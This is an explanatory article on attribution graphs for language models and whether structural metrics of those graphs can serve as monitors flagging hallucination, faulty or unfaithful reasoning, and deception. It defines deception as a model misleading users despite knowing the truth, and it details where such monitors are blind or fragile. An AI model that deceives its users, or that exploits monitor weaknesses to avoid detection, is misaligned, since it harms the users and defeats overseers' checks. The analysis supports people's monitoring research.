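# Structural metrics of attribution graphs as monitors of model misbehavior

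## What is an attribution graph, and what would a monitor read from it?

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that led a language model to a particular output. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and candidate next words. Its edges are arrows, each with a number that estimates how much one node contributed to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, draw these graphs mainly to examine them by eye. A few have begun to ask whether the shape of a graph (how dense it is, how long its paths are, whether a handful of nodes carry most of the influence) differs when a model makes something up, reasons badly or deceives. If it does, a program could measure the shape of every graph and flag possible misbehavior without anyone having to interpret the graph first.

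*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in its current form. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024. One of the prompts reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku completes it with "Austin". We can't tell from the output alone whether Haiku went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, as a person would, or had simply memorized a similar sentence from its training data.

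### From a prompt to a graph

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words or special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. For each token's position it holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which a series of layers updates one after another. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so what the model has computed at "Dallas" can reach the final "is", where the model makes its prediction. The MLP block ("multi-layer perceptron") then processes the information at each position separately, using many artificial neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and here "Austin" gets the highest.

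Neurons make poor nodes for the graph because most of them respond to many unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. So the first step is to train transcoders. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP block. It learns to produce the block's output from the same input, but it uses a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. People can recognize what many features mean from the texts that activate them most. For example, one group of features responds to Texas, and another pushes the model toward the token "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer design, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Other groups train a separate transcoder for each layer, which yields graphs of a different shape. The largest set for Haiku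 had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average. For open models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take roughly 210 and 3,844 hours, respectively, on an H100, a data-center chip.

Replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders gives the replacement model. It can run on its own, but its errors accumulate from layer to layer. To correct them for a given prompt, the method adds an error node at every layer and position that supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, behaves identically to the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland", for example, means all of them have to be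 recomputed.

The attention pattern (the weights that set how much each position draws on every other) and normalization (a division that keeps the numbers in a workable range) still depend nonlinearly on the input, so the effect of one feature would depend on all the others. The method therefore records the values both took on the prompt and holds them constant. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so contributions can be summed.

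The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effective linear weight, that is, how much the target's input rises for each unit of source activation, summed over all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention. To take invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight into a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. The incoming edges of a feature sum to the total input that it received, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. Software builds the graph backwards. It starts at the "Austin" logit, finds everything that fed into it, then finds what fed into those features, and so on down to the tokens of the prompt. The cost rises in proportion to the number of active features. It also matters for a monitor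 that each graph explains a single output token: an answer of 200 tokens calls for 200 graphs, or for a rule that picks the tokens worth tracing.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $\hat{A}$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

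$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Suppose "say Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas", and the "Austin" logit gets 50% of its input from "say Austin" and 20% directly from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the answer is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. The algorithm ranks all nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for about 80% of the total, then does the same for edges at about 98%. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand so that a person could read the graph, and any metric computed after pruning depends on them. Because the ranking uses absolute values, an edge that suppresses its target counts as much as an equally strong edge that promotes it.

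In the pruned graph for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found the two steps. "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to feed "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that skips "Texas". To check whether the original model works this way too, they intervened on it. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento".

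### What the method leaves out

The most obvious gap comes from freezing the attention patterns. The graph shows the information that moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads, which move information between tokens, took it from there. This does little harm in the Dallas example. But when Ameisen and colleagues graphed a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph only traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options. The model picked out 1945 as the right year entirely through the attention pattern, so the graph did not show how it did this.

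Later work has partly filled this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) broke attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to, and found that "correct answer" features were involved on the same question. But its graphs used a different kind of feature dictionary, which makes contributions through the MLP blocks nonlinear. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the public platform Neuronpedia could draw graphs with separate attention nodes for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, using replacement models from the OpenMOSS group. These graphs have node types that the 2025 graphs lack, so density and path length do not measure the same quantities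 on the two kinds of graph.

The error nodes are a second gap, and this one has been measured. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model for an 18-layer research model without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Haiku. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the newest comparable figures in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained transcoders for the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with an improved rule for dividing active features among layers. Their best version still left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and around 40% in the hardest middle layers.

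Two scores translate such errors into properties of the graph. Completeness is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from something other than an error node, averaged over nodes with the influential ones counting more. The replacement score is stricter: it is the share of all influence on the answer that one can trace back to the prompt through features alone. Zhuo and colleagues measured 0.902 and 0.617 on average over 100 prompts. Small local losses compound along a path, which is why the second number is so much lower, and it means that some 38% of the influence on a typical answer starts at error nodes, whose content nobody can read. An older transcoder design reached a replacement score of 0.589 in the same test, so the improvement is real but modest. (Ameisen and colleagues give 0.80 and 0.61 for a single example prompt on their research model, which is no basis for measuring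 progress between the two papers.)

Both groups measured these figures only on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly. A monitor also has to work on other prompts, where the graphs may well be less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, that Haiku refused. On the scrambled tokens, almost every node in the graph was an error node. A high share of error nodes would indicate that the text is unlike the transcoders' training data, so a monitor that treated it as a warning sign could also flag plenty of harmless but unusual text.

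Attribution graphs also omit inactive features by default, though these may explain a hallucination. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. To learn why the model invents a fact about an unfamiliar person, one needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph does not show them. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism only by comparing prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about a made-up one, Michael Batkin.

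Finally, the local replacement model can match every activation of the original model but compute them differently. Interventions give some idea of how often this happens. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence the graph had predicted. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the two responses pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged over the following layers. The graph thus predicts nearby effects fairly well but distant effects poorly, which is a problem for metrics such as path length that depend on whole chains.

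### Reading the features or measuring the shape

Most people who use these graphs interpret them by hand. They look up what each feature responds to, group features with similar roles under labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and propose an explanation of how the groups interact. This is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

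Part of the reading can now be automated. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that groups nodes by which prompt tokens drive them and which output tokens they promote. A language model then describes each group, and the system scores the description by how well a second model can use it to predict the group's behavior. The nodes are ordinary MLP neurons rather than transcoder features. The paper tests the system on questions about state capitals, including one about Dallas, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the inputs that drive each group, the model's descriptions predicted about as well as human ones, with average correlations of 0.774 for the model and 0.779 for humans. For the effects on the output, the model's descriptions did better, at 0.812 against 0.648. Reading a graph therefore no longer requires a researcher to interpret every node, but it still requires an interpretation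 of each graph and a judgment about whether the computation is a bad one.

A structural metric treats the graph as a pattern of nodes and weighted arrows and returns a number, without using the labels. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta give the most developed example in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026). They reduce each graph to a fixed-length list of numbers, called a structural fingerprint, and train a classifier to tell from the list whether a step of reasoning was correct. The list includes the density of the pruned graph, measures of how central its nodes are, and counts of active features by layer. It also includes the probability and entropy of the final prediction, which have nothing to do with the graph's shape, so a good result for the whole list doesn't show that structure alone can predict correctness. A tool by Michael Kenney, which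 Lin and colleagues describe, relies more on shape. It counts small recurring wiring patterns, or motifs, a technique from systems biology.

A structural monitor can catch an error only if the error changes how the computation is organized, and the Dallas example gives some reason to doubt that errors always do. The graph for the Oakland prompt was analogous to the one for Dallas, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. Shape alone would hardly distinguish the two, which doesn't matter here because both answers are right. But suppose that a model wrongly placed Dallas in California. The chain might run from "Dallas" through "California" to "say Sacramento", with the same number of steps and the same hubs as the correct graph, and only the content would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that failures of reasoning, at least, do change how the computation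 is organized, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### What the monitor should catch, and how to score it

A monitor is a procedure that scores each output of a model and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It might look for several kinds of misbehavior. Their names overlap in everyday speech, but a graph has to meet rather different requirements for a monitor to detect each kind.

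A hallucination is an output that states something false or unsupported as if the model knew it, such as confidently naming Houston as the capital of Texas. A reasoning error is an incorrect step in a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Zhao and colleagues labeled every step as correct or incorrect. A small program can do this with certainty for synthetic arithmetic. For school mathematics problems, they used a stronger language model to label the steps and reviewed a substantial part of its labels by hand.

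Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* that unfaithful reasoning is different from incorrect reasoning. If Haiku had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" but had used only the memorized shortcut, every statement would be true, but the explanation would still misdescribe the computation. They look for such cases by comparing the written reasoning with the traced reasoning. They trace only selected tokens in each sentence because graphs for a complete chain of thought require too much computation.

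A model deceives when its output induces a false belief although the model internally represents the truth. A model that represents Austin as the capital of Texas but outputs "Houston" to mislead the user is deceptive, while a model that outputs "Houston" because it has the fact wrong is mistaken. The output is the same in both cases, which is a large part of the appeal of examining the model's internals. The identical output also makes deception harder to label than an arithmetic error, and individual studies use their own, narrower definitions.

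Tests of such monitors often report two figures, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the bad output scores higher in three of the four bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures the ranking as a whole and does not determine the threshold for flagging. FPR@95 is the share of good cases wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad ones. With an FPR@95 of 0.40, a monitor at that threshold flags 400 of every 1,000 good outputs. Neither figure depends on how rare the bad cases are, but much of a monitor's usefulness in practice does.

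### Why compare with the brain

Attribution graphs resemble connectomes, which neuroscientists have long studied. A connectome is a graph of the brain in which the nodes are regions and the edges are connections, either anatomical (bundles of nerve fibers reconstructed from scans) or functional (correlations between the activity of two regions over time). Lindsey and colleagues liken their attribution graphs to a wiring diagram of the brain, and Ameisen and colleagues write of estimating a "connectome" of the replacement model. For about two decades, researchers have computed centrality, modularity, path length and density on connectomes in the hope of diagnosing conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, so these metrics have a track record as markers of malfunction in a poorly understood system. The parallel is loose in places. A person has one brain, which changes slowly,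 and the edges of a connectome usually have no direction, whereas an attribution graph is directed and new for every output. Researchers can also rerun a language model on the same prompt, switch off a feature and rebuild the graph repeatedly, which clinicians cannot do with a patient's brain.

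## What do centrality, modularity and path length measure on such a graph?

Graph theorists designed most structural metrics for networks like friendships, where a link runs both ways and is either present or absent. The edges of an attribution graph run only forward through the model's layers, so they never form a loop, and their weights can be negative. Software can still compute the metrics on such a graph, but a small example helps show what the results mean.

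This section's example is an invented graph with three prompt tokens (A, B and C), four features (F1 to F4) and one output (L). F1 and F2 are in one layer, and F3 and F4 are in the next. The graph has nine weighted edges: A→F1 0.5, B→F1 0.4, B→F2 0.3, C→F2 0.3, F1→F3 0.6, F2→F3 0.2, F2→F4 0.15, F3→L 0.7 and F4→L 0.1. Each weight is the share of the target's input that comes from the source. The rest comes from error nodes, which the example leaves out. Unless otherwise noted, the metrics below count each edge as one hop and ignore its weight.

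### Density and centrality

Density is the share of possible edges that exist. With $N$ nodes and $E$ edges,

$$D = \frac{E}{N(N-1)}$$

which gives 9/56, or 0.161. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that a low value indicates a breakdown in the flow of information. But the formula assumes that any node could link to any other. In the example only 23 of the 56 ordered pairs could have an edge, since nothing runs backward or within a layer, so the graph has 39% of the edges it could have. No graph without loops can exceed a density of 0.5 on this formula.

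The degree of a node is the number of its edges. A feature with many incoming edges combines many inputs, and one with many outgoing edges feeds into many later features. The average degree is $2E/N$, here 2.25. This always equals $2(N-1)$ times the density, so the two metrics give the same information for a given number of nodes. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both to study models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and takes high values as a sign that the model integrated the evidence.

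Centrality is a general name for scores of how important a node is. There is no agreed definition: the contents pages of Shvydun's *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) list more than 300. Betweenness, one of the most common, counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

For each pair of nodes $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}$ counts how many routes tie for shortest, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ counts how many of these go through $v$. For instance, two of the three shortest paths from B to L pass through F2, so this pair adds 2/3 to F2's score. Summed over all pairs, F2 has the highest score (5.17), followed by F3 (3.67), F1 (2.83) and F4 (1.33).

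F2 has the highest betweenness but carries only about a fifth of the three tokens' influence on L. High betweenness would indicate a bottleneck if contributions took only the shortest path, but in an attribution graph they travel along all paths at once, and the strong paths carry more. Summed over all paths, as in pruning, the tokens' influence on L is 0.471, of which 0.378 passes through F1 and 0.093 through F2.

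Weighted betweenness can do better, but common graph software treats a large weight as a long distance, so an analyst has to invert the attribution weights first, for example by using one divided by the weight. F3 then leads with 5, and F1 and F2 tie at 4. Without the inversion, F2 leads with 6, and F4, the weakest feature in the graph, scores higher than F1 and F3. Zhao and colleagues' list of metrics includes weighted betweenness but doesn't specify how to convert weights to distances.

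PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, imagines a walker who follows outgoing edges at random and occasionally jumps to a random node. The score of a node is the share of time that the walker spends there:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{k_u^{out}}$$

where $k_u^{out}$ is the number of edges leaving $u$ and $\alpha$ is usually 0.85. (At a node with no outgoing edges, the walker always jumps.) Guo and colleagues use the highest PageRank in a graph to tell whether one hub dominates the flow of evidence. In the example, the highest score, 0.31, belongs to L, simply because every route ends there. The walker also has to choose between F3 and F4 on leaving F2, so PageRank splits F2's score between them. A real feature doesn't have to choose. Two later features can both use its full activation, because reading it in one place does not use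 it up.

### Path length

The distance $d(s,t)$ is the number of edges on the shortest path from $s$ to $t$, and the characteristic path length is the average distance over all pairs. Researchers interpret short paths in a connectome as a sign that distant regions can exchange information quickly. In an attribution graph, a long path could mean that the model reached the answer through several intermediate steps.

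Most pairs in a directed graph have no path between them. In the example, only 19 of the 56 ordered pairs have one, and their average distance is 1.68. An analyst can leave out pairs without a path, as this average does, or ignore the direction of the edges. A third option is global efficiency, the average of $1/d$ over all pairs, which counts an unreachable pair as zero.

Zhao and colleagues also measure the shortest path from any prompt token to any output token. They hypothesize that a long or missing path is a strong sign that the model is ignoring its instructions or context. But the residual stream gives each feature a direct route to later features, and each token a direct route to the output. If one direct edge from a prompt token to an output token survives pruning, the shortest path has length 1, no matter how much of the computation took a longer route. In the Dallas graph, a similar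 shortcut skips the interesting part, the "Texas" features.

The longest directed path avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues use it to measure the depth of reasoning, and they take larger values to suggest more compositional reasoning. But its length is limited because every edge has to lead to a later layer. In a model with 32 layers, like the one they mainly studied, a path through one node per layer has at most about 33 edges. This limit depends on how nodes are defined. Guo and colleagues define a node as a token position at a given layer, but they also describe adding up contributions into edges between tokens. If that merges the layers, the limit becomes the number of tokens, and longer prompts allow longer paths. A single weak edge can also lengthen the longest path without changing the answer.

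Error nodes distort both measures. An error node has no incoming edges, so a chain of reasoning that passes through one seems to start there and looks shorter than it is.

### Clustering, modularity and the small-world index

The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of its neighbors that are also linked to each other:

$$C_v = \frac{2t_v}{k_v(k_v-1)}$$

where $t_v$ is the number of triangles that include $v$, and $k_v$ is its degree. The coefficient of the graph is the average over all nodes. In a group of friends it measures how close-knit the group is. In the example it is exactly zero, because all edges run between neighboring layers and such edges cannot form a triangle. A triangle needs an edge that skips a layer, like the shortcut in the Dallas graph. On an attribution graph, then, clustering mostly measures how often a shortcut accompanies a longer route. That may be worth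 knowing, but it isn't what the name suggests.

Guo and colleagues instead count patterns of three nodes. One of their metrics is the share of triples with no edges, which they interpret as fragmentation. In the example, 17 of the 56 possible triples have no edges, a share of 0.30. A random graph with the same number of nodes and edges would have a share of about 0.31, so here the metric adds almost no information beyond density. The interpretations can also fit the metrics loosely. For example, the paper defines a "branch" as two nodes that point to the same third node, so that information merges, but its discussion of the results interprets a high share of branches as nodes distributing information to several others.

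Modularity measures how well a graph divides into groups with many edges inside them and few between them. For a given division into groups $c$,

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{m_c}{E} - \left( \frac{k_c}{2E} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $m_c$ is the number of edges inside the group and $k_c$ is the total degree of its nodes. The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside the group by chance if one rewired the graph at random and let every node keep its degree. An algorithm then searches for the division with the highest $Q$. The best one for the example, ignoring direction, puts A, B and F1 in one group and everything else in the other, with a $Q$ of 0.22.

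A module in an attribution graph could be a distinct part of the computation, such as the features involved in recalling which state Dallas is in, or it could merely reflect the features' token positions or layers. Features at the same position can influence each other directly through the residual stream, whereas features at different positions need an attention head to connect them. An algorithm may therefore return one module per token, or one per block of neighboring layers, regardless of what the model is computing. Using a randomly rewired graph for comparison makes this more likely, because rewiring permits edges that the model could never have, such as one from the output back to the prompt. To check for this, one can compare the modules with the position and layer of each node, or use a comparison graph with only forward edges.

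The small-world index combines clustering and path length. A small-world network has tightly knit neighborhoods, like a village, yet short paths between any two nodes, like an airline network. The index compares both properties with those of a randomized graph:

$$S = \frac{C / C_{rand}}{\ell / \ell_{rand}}$$

where $\ell$ is the characteristic path length. Researchers usually call a network small-world if $S$ is well above 1. In a computation, a high value might mean that local groups of features do specialized work and a few long edges combine the results. In the example $S$ is zero because there are no triangles.

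### What disappears when edges lose their direction and sign

Ignoring edge direction creates paths that influence cannot follow. In the example, A and C both feed into the computation, but neither can influence the other. The undirected graph still places them four hops apart, which is longer than any directed path in the graph, and the average path length includes this distance.

Signs matter even more, because contributions can cancel. If one feature adds 3 to a node's input and another subtracts 3, the net effect is zero, but a metric based on absolute values counts both as strong influences. Suppose F2 suppresses F3, so their edge is −0.2 instead of 0.2. B's influence on the output then falls from 0.215 to 0.131, and C's changes from 0.047 to −0.038, so C now works against the answer. None of the metrics change if they are computed from absolute values. Discarding negative edges instead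 lowers F2's betweenness from 5.17 to 3.5, tying it with F1's. Neither method is safe for hallucination, where suppression may be what matters most, as with Haiku's "can't answer" features.

Brain researchers face the same choice, because the activity of two regions can be negatively correlated. *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders* (Hallquist and Hillary, 2018) reviewed 106 studies. Of these, 57.5% did not make clear how they handled negative edges, 21.7% discarded them, and 9.4% took their absolute values.

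### What one pruning threshold does

Now delete every edge below 0.25. Three edges go: F2→F3, F2→F4 and F4→L. F4 has no edges left, so it goes too.

| Metric | All edges | Edges of at least 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and edges | 8 and 9 | 7 and 6 |
| Density | 0.161 | 0.143 |
| Average degree | 2.25 | 1.71 |
| Betweenness of F1 | 2.83 | 4 |
| Betweenness of F2 | 5.17 | 0 |
| Betweenness of F3 | 3.67 | 3 |
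| Highest PageRank (L) | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average path length, with direction | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Average path length, ignoring direction | 2.04 | 2.38 |
| Highest modularity, ignoring direction | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The model's computation is the same in both columns, but F2 drops from the most central node to the bottom, and F1 takes its place. Token C no longer reaches the output, so an analyst might conclude that the model ignored it, though it supplied about a tenth of the prompt's influence. Paths get slightly shorter if we follow edge direction, because the pairs that lost their connection no longer count, but longer if we ignore it. The graph also looks considerably more modular. Its density is 0.143, but would be 0.107 if F4 were kept as an isolated node.

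Pruning by influence, the usual method, is more sensible than cutting edges at a fixed weight. Real graphs also have thousands of edges, so deleting one matters less. But any cutoff will still have edges close to it on both sides.

### Why size and density drive most of the metrics

If wrong answers have graphs with longer paths and lower clustering than right answers, one has to check whether the graphs differ in size before concluding that errors change how the computation is organized. Longer prompts add nodes, and so does uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues trace each graph back from as many candidate output tokens as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, so an uncertain prediction has several output nodes while a very confident one has only one. Any metric that varies with size may therefore partly reflect the model's confidence, which is available without a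 graph.

Most metrics vary with graph size. In *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010) examined how they depend on the number of nodes and the average degree when the type of network stays the same. The dependence differs from one type to another. In a ring where each node links to its 10 nearest neighbors, the average path has about 5 steps with 100 nodes and about 10 with 200. In a random graph with the same degree, the average path grows only from about 2.0 to 2.3 steps. Correcting for size therefore requires knowing the type of network, which is usually what the analysis is supposed to find out.

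Many researchers divide each metric by its value in a random graph of the same size, but this can increase the effect of size. The ring's clustering coefficient is about 0.67 at both sizes, so the raw metric correctly shows no difference. The random graph's coefficient halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, so the normalized clustering doubles, from about 7 to 13, though the type of network is the same. The small-world index has the same problem. When van Wijk and colleagues computed it on anatomical data from five people, they got 7.84 with 998 brain regions and 1.84 after merging them into 66. In their simulations, size explained only part of the difference, and merging regions may also have changed the type of network.

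Keeping, say, the strongest 15% of connections in every graph gives them all the same density, but it can still make comparisons misleading. *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks* (van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues, 2017) compared 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 healthy controls, using correlations between the activity of 68 brain regions. At equal density, the patients' networks had higher global efficiency (p = 0.028), which researchers commonly interpret as a more random organization. But the patients' correlations were also 4.8% weaker overall. Reaching 15% density in their networks therefore meant including weaker correlations, which are more often noise, and random edges raise efficiency by acting as shortcuts. When the four patients with the weakest connectivity and the four controls with the strongest were removed, the difference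 in efficiency was no longer significant (p = 0.43). Removing eight people at random left it significant (p = 0.027). Across all participants, efficiency and overall connectivity had a correlation of −0.87.

The same effect appeared within healthy individuals. In 466 scans, each split in half, the half with weaker connectivity tended to have higher efficiency, even though both halves came from the same person a few minutes apart.

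Comparing graphs at equal density can also make a difference in some nodes appear as a difference in others. Hallquist and Hillary simulated 50 patients and 50 controls. In the patients, they strengthened the connections of three nodes and weakened those of three others so slightly that the change was not significant. At equal density, the weakened nodes appeared to have far fewer connections in patients (an average t statistic of −6.5, where anything beyond about −2 is significant), because the strengthened nodes took up more of the fixed number of edges. With a fixed cutoff for connection strength instead, the average was −1.75. Adding density as a control variable in the statistical model reproduced the error, with an average of −6.6.

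Attribution graphs are usually pruned to keep a fixed share of influence instead of a fixed density, but this has a similar weakness. A small graph can account for 80% of the influence when a few strong features drive the output, but the graph must include many weak nodes to reach that share when influence is spread thinly. Graph size therefore measures how concentrated the influence is. This might well differ between right and wrong answers, but a classifier could get it from a list of influence scores, without any paths or modules. A study that reports a difference in path length or clustering should therefore show that the metric still predicts errors among graphs of similar size, density and total influence.

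### How the choice of null graph can reverse a finding

A modularity of 0.6 or a path length of 4 means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is a null graph, a randomized graph that keeps chosen properties of the original. The simplest kind keeps only the number of nodes and edges. A stricter kind also keeps the degree of every node, which preserves the hubs.

The network that Gromov and Evdokimov (2026) analyze in *Direct cognition problem* resembles an attribution graph. Its 841 nodes are mathematical statements, and its 1,573 arrows run from the premises of each proof step to the conclusion. Ignoring direction, they measured a clustering coefficient of 0.0202 and an average path length of 4.177. Against ten null graphs that kept every node's degree, the small-world index was 0.636, so they concluded that the network was not small-world despite its short paths. But the standard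 approximations for a plain random graph of this size give a clustering coefficient of about 0.0045 and a path length of about 5.1, which raise the index to about 5.5 and make the same network look clearly small-world.

The reversal is due to hubs. A few statements serve as premises in many proofs, and a graph with such hubs has short paths and a fair number of triangles even after random rewiring. A plain random graph has no hubs, so using it as the baseline makes effects of the network's degrees alone look like effects of its organization. It is a poor comparison for attribution graphs too, because they also have hubs, including the output nodes. A null graph that preserves only degrees is also inadequate because it allows edges to run backward through the layers.

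Modularity also needs to be compared with null graphs. The proof network's modularity was 0.622, only 0.083 above the average of 0.539 for its null graphs. Gromov and Evdokimov also examined a larger network of 11,772 statements in two versions, with the same statements and logic but different rules for recording edges. The first version recorded only the first proof of each statement, and the second recorded every inference they had enumerated, which raised the number of edges from 19,461 to 262,655. This change alone lowered modularity from 0.675 to 0.058 and raised clustering from 0.035 to 0.338.

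Even with a suitable null graph, a whole-network metric can miss large local changes. In another simulation, Hallquist and Hillary strengthened connections within two brain modules in controls and within a third in patients. The number of connections within these modules differed sharply between the groups, but the small-world index did not differ significantly at any density.

### The limits of modularity

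Modularity has two further problems that no pruning threshold solves. One is that maximizing it can fail to find modules below a certain size, even when they are clearly defined, as Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) showed in *Resolution limit in community detection*.

An extreme case, like those *Absence of a resolution limit in in-block nestedness* (2020) describes, is a network of cliques, groups in which every node links to every other. Suppose 30 cliques of five nodes form a ring, with a single edge between each clique and the next. The network has 330 edges, and a drawing of it would clearly show 30 groups. Yet treating each clique as a module gives a $Q$ of 0.876, while merging neighboring cliques into 15 pairs gives 0.888, so maximizing $Q$ gives the wrong grouping. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) explains that in a large network, the expected number of edges between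 two small groups can be less than one. Here it is 0.73, so the single edge between two neighboring cliques is more than chance would predict, and merging them raises $Q$.

*Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) puts the limit at $\sqrt{E/2}$ edges inside the group, where $E$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. An attribution graph that starts with 5 million edges has about 10,000 after pruning, so groups with fewer than about 70 internal edges are at risk of being merged into larger modules. A handful of "Texas" features could easily fall below that. Because the limit depends on the size of the graph, the same group of features might count as a module on a short prompt but be merged into a larger one on a long prompt.

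The other problem is that many different divisions score almost equally well. In the example, the best division of the full graph has a $Q$ of 0.222, but two divisions into three groups reach 0.216, and they differ in whether F4 belongs with C and F2 or with F3 and L. After pruning, a division into two groups and a division into three tie exactly for the highest $Q$. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset showed in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2010) that this is typical and that the number of high-scoring divisions can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In three metabolic networks, such divisions differed even in which nodes belonged to the largest modules.

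A second run of the algorithm may group the features differently, which matters most to someone who wants to know which features work together. A monitor that uses only the value of $Q$ is less affected, because the alternative groupings have nearly the same $Q$. But Good and colleagues also found that the highest attainable $Q$ depends strongly on the size of the network and the number of modules in it, so $Q$ is hard to compare between short and long prompts.

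## Do graph metrics separate wrong or hallucinated answers from correct ones?

Graph metrics separate wrong answers from correct ones to some extent. Two research groups have trained classifiers on attribution graphs to do this, and both classifiers did better than the simpler scores the groups chose for comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested single steps of reasoning, and Guo and colleagues tested answers to questions about retrieved documents. But accuracy varies widely from task to task, and neither study shows that most of it comes from the shape of the graphs rather than their size or the activity of particular features. There is even less evidence that graph metrics can detect hallucination in the narrower sense.

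### Errors in single steps of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, write out solutions to three kinds of problems. The Boolean problems combine "True" and "False" with "and", "or" and "not". The arithmetic problems add, subtract and multiply single-digit numbers. The rest come from GSM8K, a public set of school math word problems. The researchers split each solution into steps, built one attribution graph per step and computed each graph's structural fingerprint.

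The fingerprint contains three kinds of metrics. Global statistics include the number of nodes and the probability and entropy of the model's prediction. Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in. Topological metrics include density, centrality and path length. A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, learned to predict from these metrics whether a step was wrong.

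Wrong steps are rare in all three sets. They make up about 250 of the 126,624 Boolean steps (0.2%), 1,900 of the 155,434 arithmetic steps (1.2%) and 580 of the 8,737 GSM8K steps (6.6%). Zhao and colleagues held back a fifth of the Boolean and arithmetic data for testing, so the Boolean result depends on only about 50 wrong steps.

They labeled the Boolean and arithmetic steps in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged each step, and a program checked whether the expression's value had changed when the smaller model was asked to restate the simplified expression after each step. They kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. This gave cleaner labels but removed the ambiguous steps that a monitor would have to handle in practice. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model's judgment.

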